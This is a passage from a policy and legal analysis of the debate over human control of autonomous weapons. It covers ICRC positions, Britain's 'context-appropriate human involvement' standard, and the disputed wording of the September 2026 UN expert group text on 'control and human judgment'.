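In the September session, the ICRC told states that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, but does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The ICRC did not consider this a new standard, because existing rules already oblige users to anticipate, direct and limit their weapons' effects. It said that Switzerland, Ireland and France, among others, had made the same point that day. Canada also accepted that control could be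 direct or indirect, and that people could exercise it before or during an attack.

This position was consistent with ICRC (2021), which had linked the loss of human control to the difficulty of anticipating and limiting what autonomous weapons do. Two months after the session, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) still urged states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". The organisation uses the campaigners' phrase, but it reads existing law as requiring something much looser than human approval of each strike.

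The best argument for this reading is that it explains why people accept ordinary weapons. A gunner cannot recall a shell, but has control in a useful sense because he or she can know before firing roughly where it will land, how far the blast will reach and who is nearby.

Users of an autonomous weapon need to know more. The ICRC's position paper says that they must understand the weapon's sensors, target profile and likely effects where they activate it, including how darkness, bad weather or enemy deception might affect it. They need a reasonable degree of certainty, but not perfect prediction. They must also allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and the strike. If they activate a weapon without knowing what else might trigger it, the attack is indiscriminate, even if the weapon happens to hit a tank.

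The ICRC also addresses the worry about stretching the word "attack" by counting each occasion on which the weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack that begins at activation. If a drone destroys four radars in an afternoon, its user has launched four attacks, and each must be lawful. The user may consider the military advantage of each strike in light of a larger operation, such as the destruction of an air-defence system, but that operation must have definite limits.

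Horowitz and Scharre arrived at a similar reading from military practice. They looked at soldiers entering a building, pilots firing at aircraft beyond visual range, ships launching missiles, and automatic defences. The people involved had very different amounts of time and information, and some of them could not recall their weapons. Horowitz and Scharre concluded that meaningful human control has three essential elements:

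- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have had proper training.

None of these elements requires a person to approve each target or stop the weapon after launch. One person doesn't need to know everything either, since a pilot may rely on a target that other people have checked, and each remains responsible for their own part. Horowitz and Scharre's definition of control is therefore very close to the US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". It is hard to name a weapon that their definition excludes and the US standard clearly allows. They use the US directive's rules on testing, interfaces, time limits and training as examples of how to keep weapons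 controllable, and Horowitz later spoke for the Pentagon about that directive.

They begin with weapons that armed forces already use and look for a definition that fits them all. This is a weakness, because the resulting definition is unlikely to condemn current practice. It also gives little guidance on how long a decision stays informed. A pilot's missile usually reaches its target soon after launch, but a drone can search for hours.

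Amoroso and Tamburrini press this objection against the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. For example, a commander might send a drone in the morning to hunt for mobile radars over empty country, but the assessment behind that decision would be wrong by the afternoon if the enemy had moved a radar next to a school. Bangladesh similarly warned in September that references to indirect control should not let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural".

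Under the ICRC's test, the commander should have foreseen that the radar might move, since enemies often move mobile radars, and should have cut the time or area of the search until the risk was acceptable. Article 36 argues more generally that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer time mean less control. It adds that people may understand a large area of sea better than a small area of land, which is a good reason not to set the same area limit everywhere. But without numerical limits, commanders and their governments will usually be the first to decide what was foreseeable, and they may judge their own conduct leniently.

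Another complaint is that control over effects adds nothing, because it only repeats what IHL requires. Horowitz and Scharre describe two schools of thought. One sees meaningful human control as a principle that helps people comply with existing law. The other sees it as an additional requirement, so a weapon could satisfy every existing rule and still be illegal for lack of control. The ICRC takes the first view of control over effects, but thinks writing the requirement down would still be useful because states disagree about which limits on autonomous weapons follow from existing law. It proposes specific rules where it wants to go beyond that law.

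### The rules the ICRC wants in addition

In its position paper, the ICRC asks for a treaty with two prohibitions. One is the ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The other would cover unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose functioning and effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, because of their design or how they are used. The ICRC thinks these are likely to include some swarms as well as weapons with machine learning.

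All remaining autonomous weapons would be subject to a combination of restrictions:

- They could attack only military objectives by nature, such as tanks.
- Users would have to limit the duration and area of each operation.
- They would also have to limit its scale, including the number of engagements.
- They could use the weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- They would need to be able to supervise and stop the weapons as far as feasible.

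The ICRC describes these rules, which are still only proposals, as "additional and complementary" to IHL. In September it accepted that the details of measures such as limits on time and area would vary from case to case, but insisted that states could not treat the measures as optional.

The ICRC's working paper of August 2026 shows that these rules are separate from "control". The ICRC endorsed the draft's paragraph on "human judgement and control" and its practical measures, but objected that the draft contained neither a ban on targeting people nor a limit to military objectives by nature. It said these omissions significantly undermined the text. They would hardly matter if "control" already implied both rules. Human Rights Watch likewise asked in January for a ban on systems without control and, separately, a ban on systems that target people.

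Even so, the ICRC connects the rules to control. In a June advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) traced its humanitarian, legal and ethical concerns to the user's reduced ability to control force. In September it presented the prohibitions as one layer of control, which would first rule out the weapons hardest to control and then restrict the others. But only some of the rules follow from "control".

### Whether the rules follow from "control"

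The ban on unpredictable weapons does follow from requiring control over effects. Users cannot limit effects that they cannot anticipate, so a weapon whose effects no user could ever anticipate fails this requirement in every setting. Existing law probably also bans such weapons as indiscriminate by nature. The draft that the ICRC endorsed already prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires.

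The ban on autonomous weapons that target people is harder to derive from human control. A rule requiring a person to approve each strike would exclude these weapons, but it would also exclude autonomous weapons that target tanks, so it doesn't justify singling out people. A rule requiring only supervision might allow some weapons that target people, for example if an operator could see a soldier surrender and had time to call off the strike.

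Of the three readings, control over effects comes closest to justifying the ICRC's proposed ban. Because a soldier can surrender or fall wounded within seconds, someone who activates a weapon beforehand cannot be confident that every strike will be lawful. This argument rules out nearly all realistic uses. But the ban applies "in all circumstances", and the ICRC says only that it is "difficult to envisage" combat situations without a significant risk of violations, so the remaining cases need another justification.

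The working paper gives several reasons for a ban. Police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law lets them use force only as a last resort. States and armed groups might modify or misuse them, and criminals or terrorists might acquire them. These reasons are serious, but they do not depend on whether a particular user controls the effects of a particular attack. The position paper also acknowledges that states have banned weapons that the general rules of IHL would not have prohibited in every case. For example, states banned blinding lasers because of what they do to people's eyes, even though a soldier may be able to aim one very precisely.

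One could still justify the ban by arguing that letting a machine pick which person to kill is itself a loss of control, however predictable the machine is. But this argument uses "control" to mean approval, which the ICRC does not find in IHL. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has taken a position closer to this one. Al-Monitor (2026) quotes him as saying that international law must ban machines that select a target and take a life "without human control and judgement". His wording makes the ban depend on the absence of control, so a government could argue that it doesn't cover a closely supervised anti-personnel weapon. The ICRC's ban would cover that weapon however closely it was supervised, because the ban depends on who the target is.

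The limit to military objectives by nature follows least directly from a duty to control effects. The ICRC reasons that a tank stays a military object from activation to strike, while a truck that soldiers have borrowed may be carrying fleeing civilians an hour later. This makes the limit a sensible way to keep effects predictable, but it would also forbid some attacks whose effects users could anticipate quite well. For example, an army might have a closed enemy depot under observation, know that every vehicle inside is a requisitioned truck carrying ammunition, and activate a weapon there for only five minutes. The limit also would not prevent all excessive harm, because a tank parked beside an occupied apartment block is a military objective by nature, and striking it could still harm the people inside excessively. A state could therefore accept a strict duty to control effects and still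 reject this limit.

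## "Human involvement": the British standard and the problem of nominal involvement

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, required "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets.

"Involvement" is the loosest of the three words in everyday speech. Someone who launches a drone is involved in its strike, and the engineer who wrote its software is too, in a sense. How much the British standard requires therefore depends on which kinds of involvement the ministry accepts.

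### What counts as involvement and who decides

The policy gives two examples of involvement. People may supervise the weapon in real time, or they may control it by setting its operating parameters, such as where it can search and what it can attack. The ministry does not require both. It argues that constant supervision could needlessly limit a weapon's performance, for example when a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may have to fire its defences faster than anyone can react. The Harpy, the radar-hunting drone, could also meet the standard through its parameters.

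An annex to the policy opposes weapons that lack "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". In a written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the government told the House of Lords that the life cycle runs from development to deployment. The word "throughout" is important because every weapon has human designers, so a rule requiring human involvement only at some stage would exclude no weapons. If people must be involved at every stage, careful design cannot make up for a deployment in which nobody made any decisions.

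The policy's ethical principles describe some of this work. Designers must build in ways for people to understand the system, operators must know enough for their role, and someone must be responsible for each risk until the system leaves service. The ministry also writes that the level of human control will vary but that the ability to exercise human judgment over outcomes is essential. Although the policy is known for the word "involvement", the ministry therefore asks for control and judgment too, and does not treat the three as rival standards.

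The policy is less clear about who decides what the context requires. The ministry promises to decide case by case, as systematically as it reviews the legality of new weapons, but the policy names no official to make the decision and lists no criteria for it. The nearest thing to a named decision-maker is the "duty holder", who must not accept responsibility for a system unless satisfied that he or she can exercise control in proportion to its risks. The US directive, by contrast, requires named senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons. The British ministry has an advisory panel of its own officials and outside experts on AI ethics, but the panel had no part in the policy on autonomous weapons.

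The ministry's later rulebook, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, treats human involvement as part of the context in which users judge whether they can rely on a system. So if a drone performs well in tests while an operator watches its video feed, the result does not show that the drone is dependable after an enemy has jammed the feed.

### The missing definition

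In September 2022, a member of the Lords asked in a written question how the ministry planned to elaborate on the phrase, so that officers would know which weapons and uses were acceptable. The following year, an MP asked the defence minister James Cartlidge to agree that weapons should always be under direct human control and never operate autonomously. According to Forces News, Cartlidge repeated the 2022 wording, which did not commit the government to direct control.

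Experts also complained that Britain had no working definition of an autonomous weapon. A 2017 military doctrine, which the ministry later withdrew, had reserved the term "fully autonomous" for machines that could understand "higher-level intent" and choose a course of action without human oversight. Enemark told a Lords inquiry in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that this seemed to cover only systems run by a highly sophisticated future AI. The British promise not to develop such weapons therefore restricted Britain very little. Watts made a similar criticism in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* in April 2023 and recommended a definition close to the American one. He noted that the Royal Navy already had the Phalanx, a gun that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles without immediate human supervision once the crew has switched it to automatic.

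The Lords committee agreed that the government should adopt an operational definition, but the government declined. The ministry had already given reasons for caution about definitions in the 2022 policy. It expected states to struggle to agree on a technical definition, and it worried that rules could become outdated or easy to circumvent. These are fair points about a treaty, but they are less convincing as reasons not to tell British officers which weapons the policy covers.

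In 2024 the UK Government told the United Nations that "fully autonomous" weapons are those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. This definition no longer depends on a futuristic machine, but it is close to circular. When Britain states that it has no fully autonomous weapons, it means roughly that it considers the human involvement in its weapons appropriate. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode fits the American definition of an autonomous weapon, but Britain can deny that it is "fully autonomous" without disagreeing with the United States about whether to use it.

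### Pressure to change the policy in 2026

The British formula does not appear to have changed in 2025 or 2026, although ministers have discussed how much autonomy it should allow machines. In May 2026, the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, said that there must be a human in the loop but also "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". He insisted that this was consistent with existing policy.

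He was right if he meant only that nobody would approve each strike, because the 2022 policy lets people exercise control by setting parameters in advance. But making human involvement optional would contradict the policy. "Out of the loop" can mean either, so British forces could give weapons considerably more autonomy without the government changing the wording of the formula.

The government began a review of its rules for uncrewed and autonomous military systems in February. Andy Burnham's new government then signed partnerships on military AI with Ukraine in August and the United States in September, according to Cole and Wilkinson's *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). In October, an MP asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), repeated the commitment to "safe, legal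 and ethical" use and announced no new standard for autonomous weapons.

### Denmark's argument from existing law

Denmark also uses the word "involvement". According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate accepted at the GGE in September 2026 that IHL has no explicit rule requiring human judgment and control. But the delegate said that using an autonomous weapon "always requires some form of human involvement" to comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. Denmark could be flexible about the term as long as the text reflected this requirement.

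The argument is plausible because these rules, especially proportionality, require assessments that somebody has to make. Denmark's position therefore rules out a weapon used without any human assessment, even though no treaty mentions "human involvement".

However, "some form" is a low minimum. Denmark added that the appropriate level depends heavily on context and need not mean constant direct control. It also welcomed that the draft no longer limits how many engagements a weapon may carry out autonomously. Nigeria wanted to keep that limit, and warned that the reference to indirect control must not permit "nominal or ineffective human involvement".

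### The operator who only presses a button

An operator can take part in every strike without assessing any of them. For example, software might mark a vehicle as hostile every few seconds and give the operator three seconds to press a button. The operator sees a symbol, with no picture of the vehicle, no information about who is nearby and no way to find out, and presses the button every time.

Under a literal reading of the usual definition, this weapon is not autonomous, because it cannot attack without further human action. A government could use the button to avoid any rule on autonomous weapons. The GGE chair's draft text of July 2024 closed this loophole by extending the description of an autonomous weapon to systems that need "only nominal human input after activation". It stated that such systems operate without "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", a phrase that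 combines the British "context-appropriate human involvement" with "judgement", the word Americans prefer.

In its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024*, the campaign organisation Article 36 welcomed the sentence as a protection against bad-faith readings. It treated context-appropriate involvement and judgment as another way of expressing meaningful human control, and argued that states must not permit any weapon or practice that lacks such control. On this view, giving an operator a button but no real chance to assess the target meets none of the three standards.

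The draft went slightly too far, though, in inferring from nominal input after activation that the weapon lacked appropriate involvement altogether. People may have made the important decisions earlier. Suppose a captain has cleared the surrounding area and set a ship's gun to fire only at incoming missiles. If that use is acceptable without a button, adding one that a sailor presses by reflex does not make it worse. The draft also prohibited autonomous weapons that operate "without appropriate control or human judgement", so its inference could have led states to ban the gun with the button while allowing the same gun without it.

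A better test is to ignore the button and ask whether everyone else's involvement would be enough. It probably would be for the ship's gun, but it would not be for the console if the vehicles were in a town and the planners had relied on the operator to tell military trucks from civilian ones, because then nobody would have made that distinction. The British policy supports this result because it requires people to understand the systems they use and to be able to exercise judgment over outcomes. Someone who read only the words "human involvement" could conclude the opposite.

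Telling the operator to be more careful would not help. In the September session, Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. The operator may be as careful as anyone could be in three seconds and still lack the capacity to assess the target.

Human review can also fail when it is more than a button press. Cole and Wilkinson describe a US strike on a school in the Iran war for which an AI algorithm reportedly identified the target. The strike allegedly relied on outdated data, and human oversight did not catch the error. Their account does not establish how much time the reviewers had, so it is unclear whether the review was nominal. But it does show that human review is not enough if the information is wrong.

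Outsiders often cannot tell nominal involvement from real involvement. Watts, who has catalogued air-defence systems and loitering munitions from public sources, told the Lords that researchers generally cannot verify an operator's role in authorising a strike. When a manufacturer says that a person approves every strike, outsiders learn little about how long that person has to decide or what they see on the screen.

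### Whether "context-appropriate" is weaker than "appropriate"

The "context-" in Britain's "context-appropriate" standard adds almost nothing to "appropriate". The United States already argues that the appropriate level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and neither country sets a minimum. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, groups "appropriate" and "context-dependent" standards together as flexible terms that focus on human judgment and do not require strict control over every action.

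The nouns differ more. A person can be involved without judging anything, like the operator at the console, so the short British formula is weaker than the American one. But the rest of the British policy also requires judgment and understanding, which removes most of that difference.

The British wording is stronger in one respect, because it requires human involvement, whereas the US directive requires only that weapons allow people to exercise judgment. But it is hard to find a weapon that the US directive would allow and the British policy would exclude because of this difference. Under either policy, officials could accept or reject the reliable drone that a commander sends out for a month over a whole region.

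### The case for the word

The main advantage of "involvement" is that it naturally covers design, testing and command as well as the moment of attack. Suppose a tester discovers that a drone mistakes buses for troop carriers in heavy rain, and a commander therefore forbids its use in bad weather. Neither controls the drone when it strikes, but together they may protect more civilians than an operator who has three seconds to decide whether to press a button.

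The United Kingdom made a version of this argument in September while supporting the phrase "control and human judgment". It warned that focusing on one point in a weapon's life cycle could cause states to overlook forms of governance that help armed forces fight lawfully. "Involvement" has only a modest advantage over "judgment" here, since the United States also counts judgment that people exercise through design and planning, and its directive regulates testing in detail. It has a clearer advantage over "control" when that means approving or stopping each strike.

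A word as broad as "involvement" also makes it easier to argue that extensive work in the laboratory makes up for very little human involvement during the attack. Even a tester who did everything right two years ago could not have known that refugees would be crossing the valley today. In its 2024 comments, Article 36 supported human control and judgment across the weapon's whole life cycle, but held that they matter most when people use the weapon. In its view, the task at the design stage is to make sure that users can later exercise that control.

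## The text states agreed in September 2026: "control and human judgment"

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) finished its report on the night of 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. That evening its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed to "stop the clock" so that the meeting could run past its deadline (United Nations, 2026, transcript). All 128 states in the convention agreed to the result (Italy's disarmament mission, 2026). The agreed text requires "control and human judgment" over lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The draft of December 2025 had required "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

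Much of the evidence about the final week comes from UN transcripts that were produced by speech-recognition software and are not official records. They are more reliable on what delegates argued than on their exact words. Paragraph numbers also changed during the week. A measure about changes to a weapon's mission parameters was 38(c) on Tuesday, 37(d) on Thursday and 36(d) by Friday evening.

### How the phrase changed

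The chair started the draft in 2024 by combining proposals from governments. In 2025 he wrote a background paper partly about the phrase for the human role. The paper appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025).

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025) states that context-appropriate human judgment and control "is needed" to keep the weapons' use and effects lawful. The singular verb treats judgment and control as one thing. Reaching Critical Will reports that the United States had objected to combining them "in a single package" because it thought a single standard left more room for different interpretations. By September 2026, the verb had been changed to the plural.

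The text also no longer included "context-appropriate", though Cuba wanted it restored. The United States had never liked the term and preferred to list the factors people should consider, such as the operational context, the limits of the people involved and the characteristics of the weapon. A separate paragraph now did roughly that. Stop Killer Robots also welcomed the removal of the idea of an "appropriate level" of control. It argued that the level should always be the same, namely sufficient, and that only the measures for reaching it should vary.

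Supporters of a strict standard had already made a concession before the final week. Sweden reminded the group that many states had wanted "meaningful human control" and had accepted the December phrase as a compromise. The chair then asked those states to make another concession by changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment".

### The dispute over word order

The phrase "control and human judgment" applies "human" only to judgment, whereas "human judgment and control" applies it to both nouns. According to the United Nations transcript of the Tuesday morning session, the chair explained that several delegations found it ambiguous to put "human" directly before "control". He offered the new order as a package with a sentence stating that human beings exercise this control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine, from the anticipated effects of the attack,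 that using the weapon will comply with IHL.

Israel, which had complained that the old phrase suggested ongoing control, supported the change. In its view, people can also exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom argued that human control is only one part of a broader set of controls, some of which govern the equipment itself, and that what matters is keeping the judgment human. Japan welcomed the new word order and the chair's explanation of control and judgment, because together they expressed what it already understood the terms to mean. The United States added that the group had never agreed on the term "human control", and that weapons have for decades had automated controls that carry out what people have judged the law to require.

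Norway was "very skeptical" and gave three reasons for keeping "human" before both "control" and "judgment". It said the word is a reminder that people should keep the central role in the use of force as machines take over tasks that people used to do. The word also makes clear that people must interpret the law and apply it to the facts, and that they must then be able to direct and limit the weapon according to their decisions.

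Pakistan's objection was more about grammar. If a text attaches "human" to judgment but not to control, a reader could conclude that a machine may control itself, even though people draw the boundary of the search area, limit the search's duration, set the target profile and keep the ability to switch the weapon off. Pakistan also wanted judgment to come first because people must decide what the law requires before they can use control to carry it out. Japan agreed that judgment comes before control in practice but still supported putting control first in the text, so the two governments disagreed more about the wording than about how people make decisions.

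China wanted the provision to center on human control, which it regarded as including judgment, but was willing to return to "human judgment and control" as a compromise. Sri Lanka feared that courts would find it harder to hold commanders criminally responsible if control became a purely technical matter, because criminal responsibility depends on what a person intended and knew. Human Rights Watch (2026) also asked the group to link "human" to both "control" and "judgment".

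The new word order would make little difference to most weapons. If a drone's software makes it abandon a strike when its camera detects a bus, that counts as "control" on the American account. It should also count as "human control" on Pakistan's, because people chose and installed the rule. The wording could matter for a weapon that set its own search area and search time, because someone might call that control without a human. But the chair's second sentence would exclude this reading by naming human beings as the ones who exercise control. Greece accepted the inversion for that reason, and Canada, Italy and Bulgaria accepted it on condition that the second sentence was kept or treated as part of the same package.

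### Ireland's proposal to keep judgment effective

The chair's second sentence was at least as contentious as the word order. Norway thought it implied that a decision before activation is always enough, although the duty of constant care can require people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Pakistan pointed to the word "provided", which could let a commander satisfy the paragraph by determining in good faith that an attack would be lawful, however little ability anyone had to restrain the weapon afterwards. The United States and Israel, by contrast, argued that the sentence demanded too much, because existing law does not require a specific determination of legal compliance. The United States added that making one is not always possible in practice.

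Ireland accepted "control and human judgment" but proposed replacement text stating that this does not imply constant direct human control, and allowing people to exercise control directly or indirectly. Either way, people would have to retain the judgment needed to determine that the weapon's effects will be lawful, and the ability to act on that judgment "throughout the operation of the system".

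Ireland was mainly concerned with how long a weapon operates by itself. The longer it does, the less anyone can infer about the eventual strike from a decision made before activation. Ireland wanted to prevent one such decision from "standing in for human judgment indefinitely", and said existing military practice already met its standard.

Singapore and Finland read the last phrase as requiring close to continuous human control. Norway answered that if the law requires a judgment at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon then. On Norway's reading, nobody has to watch a weapon whose attack ends before any reassessment could be due. Norway proposed adding a reference to reassessment "required by changing circumstances", which would have made this clearer.

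Norway's version would still be a problem for a drone that a commander sends out for a month over a whole region. The commander would have to reassess the attack many times that month, and without a link to the drone the new judgments would have no effect on it. Under the chair's sentence, a good-faith determination on the first day might have been enough. Ireland's sentence is one of the few proposals from the session that could plausibly exclude a weapon that the alternatives would allow, because it specifies how long people's judgment must remain effective. Its strict part concerns judgment, the word that the United States prefers, and a state could adopt it without using the phrase "human control".

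The United States proposed that people should give effect to their judgments "through control directly or indirectly", including by measures they take before using the weapon. Direct control means a person can steer, approve or stop the weapon while it operates. Limits that people set beforehand are a form of indirect control. Sri Lanka called "indirect" a critical loophole that would reduce control to programming before a mission, although it acknowledged the practical difficulties and was open to a compromise. Switzerland accepted indirect control provided that human judgment has a practical effect on how the weapon operates. It added that an assessment alone isn't enough, and that people must put the necessary technical and operational measures in place.

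On Tuesday afternoon the United States returned to Ireland's concern about time and proposed its own measure. According to the United Nations transcript, it called for feasible steps to change or call off an attack, or to monitor the weapon and intervene when the law requires it. This moved some way towards Ireland's position, but the American measure would require nothing when intervention isn't feasible. Ireland's sentence would still require the weapon's users to be able to act, so they might have to shorten the mission or choose a different weapon.

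When the chair presented the adopted report the following week, he said it specifies how people exercise control and human judgment. His short summary did not mention a capacity that lasts throughout the weapon's operation.

### The measures in the text

Below the general phrase, the drafts listed practical measures for putting it into effect. These come closest to telling a commander what to do. The December version had five:

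- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a person assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics.
- Those responsible for its use can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements it can carry out by itself.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
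- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- Users keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The last measure was no longer in the text by the final session, which Stop Killer Robots regretted. The ICRC asked the group to restore the stricter limit on targets, which would allow only military objectives by nature.

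The chair then removed the limit on the number of engagements. He argued that the group did not agree on it and that limiting the "scale" of an operation already covered the point. Türkiye thought a fixed number impractical for operations in which several platforms work together. Italy objected that such a limit could lead to the use of more weapons. If each drone may strike only twice, an army that wants twenty strikes can send ten drones.

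Norway conceded that "scale" included the number of engagements but wanted the explicit reference restored, because requiring fresh authorisation after a certain number of strikes is a simple way to keep a weapon in line with its commander's intent. Ireland, Portugal, Nigeria and the ICRC also wanted it restored. Norway's argument is strongest for a platform that carries many munitions. A drone that destroys itself in its first strike can strike only once, however long it searches, so limits on time and area matter much more for it.

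States disagreed about which changes the rule on mission parameters should require a person to approve. Türkiye wanted the rule to apply only while the weapon was active in an operation, and feared that a broader rule would stop a weapon from defending itself or finishing its mission when an enemy jammed its communications. The chair had deleted that limitation because he considered it undesirable at any time for a weapon to initiate and approve its own changes. Belgium wanted the approval to come from someone operating the system, because the draft would have let an employee of the manufacturer accept a new mission that the weapon proposed. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate IHL, which would have removed the need for human approval altogether.

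The disagreement over deactivation was about what should trigger it. The United States objected to "in a timely manner" because IHL sets no abstract time limits on how long a weapon may operate. It preferred the approach in the CCW's amended landmine protocol, under which a weapon should become harmless, as far as feasible, once it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated. That approach alone would not require a drone to deactivate if it were searching for a valuable radar that the enemy had just moved beside a school, because the drone would still be serving its purpose. The separate US measure on cancelling engagements would cover that case, but also only where feasible.

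A state's position on the word "control" did not predict its position on these measures. China wanted human control at the centre of the text but found the references to scale, duration and geographical scope too restrictive, and suggested keeping only the reference to types of targets. The United States opposed the term "human control" but objected that the measure on effects was too weak, because it required only that people "can" limit a weapon's effects. The American delegate said the law requires people to actually limit them.

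### Whether the measures are duties or examples

The December draft used "should" to introduce the measures and "inter alia" to show that the list was not complete. For the final session, the chair wrote that the measures "include, inter alia" those listed, and deliberately avoided verbs such as "must" and "should".

Ireland, Belgium and Bangladesh wanted firm obligations. Ireland warned that if the group accepted the new word order and also made the measures illustrative, the text would do little more than restate IHL. The ICRC also opposed making the measures optional. It pointed out that they were already a minimum, since the draft set no maximum area or duration.

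Australia said it could not support wording that required these measures in all circumstances. The Republic of Korea, Finland and Canada also saw them as options that depend on the context, and Israel wanted the text to say that the measures "can include, where appropriate" the items on the list. These states have a reasonable case where a particular measure would be pointless or impossible. But if every measure is optional, a government can accept the whole list without changing how it uses its weapons.

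The United States took a position in between. It would have preferred a longer list of options, but it named three measures that the rules on attacks always require: using the weapon within a responsible chain of command, assessing its anticipated effects, and limiting harm to civilians. It thought intervening in an attack or neutralising a weapon would sometimes not be feasible. A short compulsory list might be more useful than a long voluntary one, though an army that follows IHL should already be doing all three.

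Norway called the chair's introduction to the list "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan wanted the measures to be obligations but was prepared to keep the chair's wording if the alternative was a list from which states could choose. This ambiguity probably explains how the measures were agreed in a body where any state can block a decision, but it also allows governments to keep disagreeing about what they accepted.

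On Thursday the chair circulated a revised draft that split the first measure in two, with the responsible chain of command first and the rest second, according to the United Nations transcript. He also replaced "substantially" with "material" in the rule on changes to mission parameters. That rule was still in the text on Friday evening, when Türkiye recorded its own interpretation of it. Türkiye also listed several paragraphs in which "must" expresses an obligation, but not the paragraph containing the measures. The list was not exhaustive, but the omission is consistent with the chair's earlier decision to avoid such verbs in that part of the text.

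### Which weapons the text covers

The characterisation of autonomous weapons in paragraph 25 determines which weapons all of this applies to. The chair called it a working characterisation, and states can still change it.

In the final week, delegates disagreed over whether to describe components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage a target, or components that "can" do so. Israel and Greece preferred "to", which ties the definition to the functions that the components perform. The United Kingdom, Norway and others wanted "can", and they prevailed in substance. Before the adoption, the chair put on record that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description. It makes no difference what a weapon was designed for or what it mainly does, and the group had considered and rejected proposals to define the weapons that way. A manufacturer therefore cannot take a drone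 out of the category by marketing it as a surveillance aircraft.

The text also excludes a system from the characterisation when the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack have themselves determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". A broad reading of this exclusion could have left no systems in the category, because "all enemy tanks in the valley" could count as a group. The chair recorded that the phrase means a grouping that the personnel have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they choose only a class of targets and the system selects which members of the class to attack, the system is still an autonomous weapon.

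Earlier in the week, Norway had said that a vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target, and that "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" is a specific group, even if nobody has picked out each tank. It considered being an enemy vehicle only a trait. Norway thought that even three individually identified combatants in different parts of the battlefield would not count as a group, because they are not together in space and time.

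This is almost the same distinction that the US directive makes between a formation of tanks and a model of tank. But the directive classifies a semi-autonomous weapon by what its users intend it to do, while the Geneva text starts from what the weapon can do. The exclusion is slightly inconsistent with that starting point, because it depends on what people have decided in a particular attack. The same missile could therefore be inside or outside the category depending on how its crew uses it, as it could under the directive.

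Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also determined the circumstances of the engagement, because an operator might name a specific target and release a weapon that finds it much later, in circumstances that nobody predicted. The United States suggested "timing of attack" instead. Singapore objected that people can anticipate circumstances but cannot determine them, since the weather changes and enemies react. China pointed out that operators of some weapons dating back to the First World War cannot know the moment of engagement in advance, and feared that a strict test of timing would bring many ordinary weapons into the category. The understanding that the chair read out on Friday concerned who determines the group of targets and did not mention timing.

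### What the final text lost

On Thursday the chair removed a paragraph saying that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and the chair thought "should" would weaken states' existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The deleted paragraph came closest in the draft to banning types of weapon, because it covered possession and trade. The other prohibitions in the December draft concern what people do with the weapons, such as using them when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as IHL requires.

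Human Rights Watch reported that, besides the references to design and development, states cut the reference to ethical considerations and the requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Those requirements matter for control over a weapon's effects. In its August working paper, ICRC (2026) treated them as a complement to the prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. Without them, the text gives engineers less guidance on how to build a weapon whose effects users can anticipate. The chair said that the adopted text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This more general requirement partly overlaps with the ones that were cut.

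Human Rights Watch also wrote that the text had narrowed from all international law to IHL alone, which may be too pessimistic. The chair described the adopted standard as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase the United States had taken from the convention's preamble and proposed. Norway had understood it to include human rights law to the extent that it applies in armed conflict. The change is still a setback for those who wanted the text to recognise other bodies of law more explicitly.

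Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered the result a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, and reported that it affirms the need for "human control and judgment". The agreed text says "control and human judgment", although Human Rights Watch had asked the group to keep "human" before "control". Austria was more bitter about the process. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, according to the United Nations transcript.

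### Türkiye's statement and the November conference

Before states adopted the text, Türkiye stated that it was joining the consensus on the understanding that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It understood "must" in the text to reflect obligations that each state already has. It added that the rule on mission parameters does not prevent a weapon from navigating or protecting itself within limits that a person has authorised.

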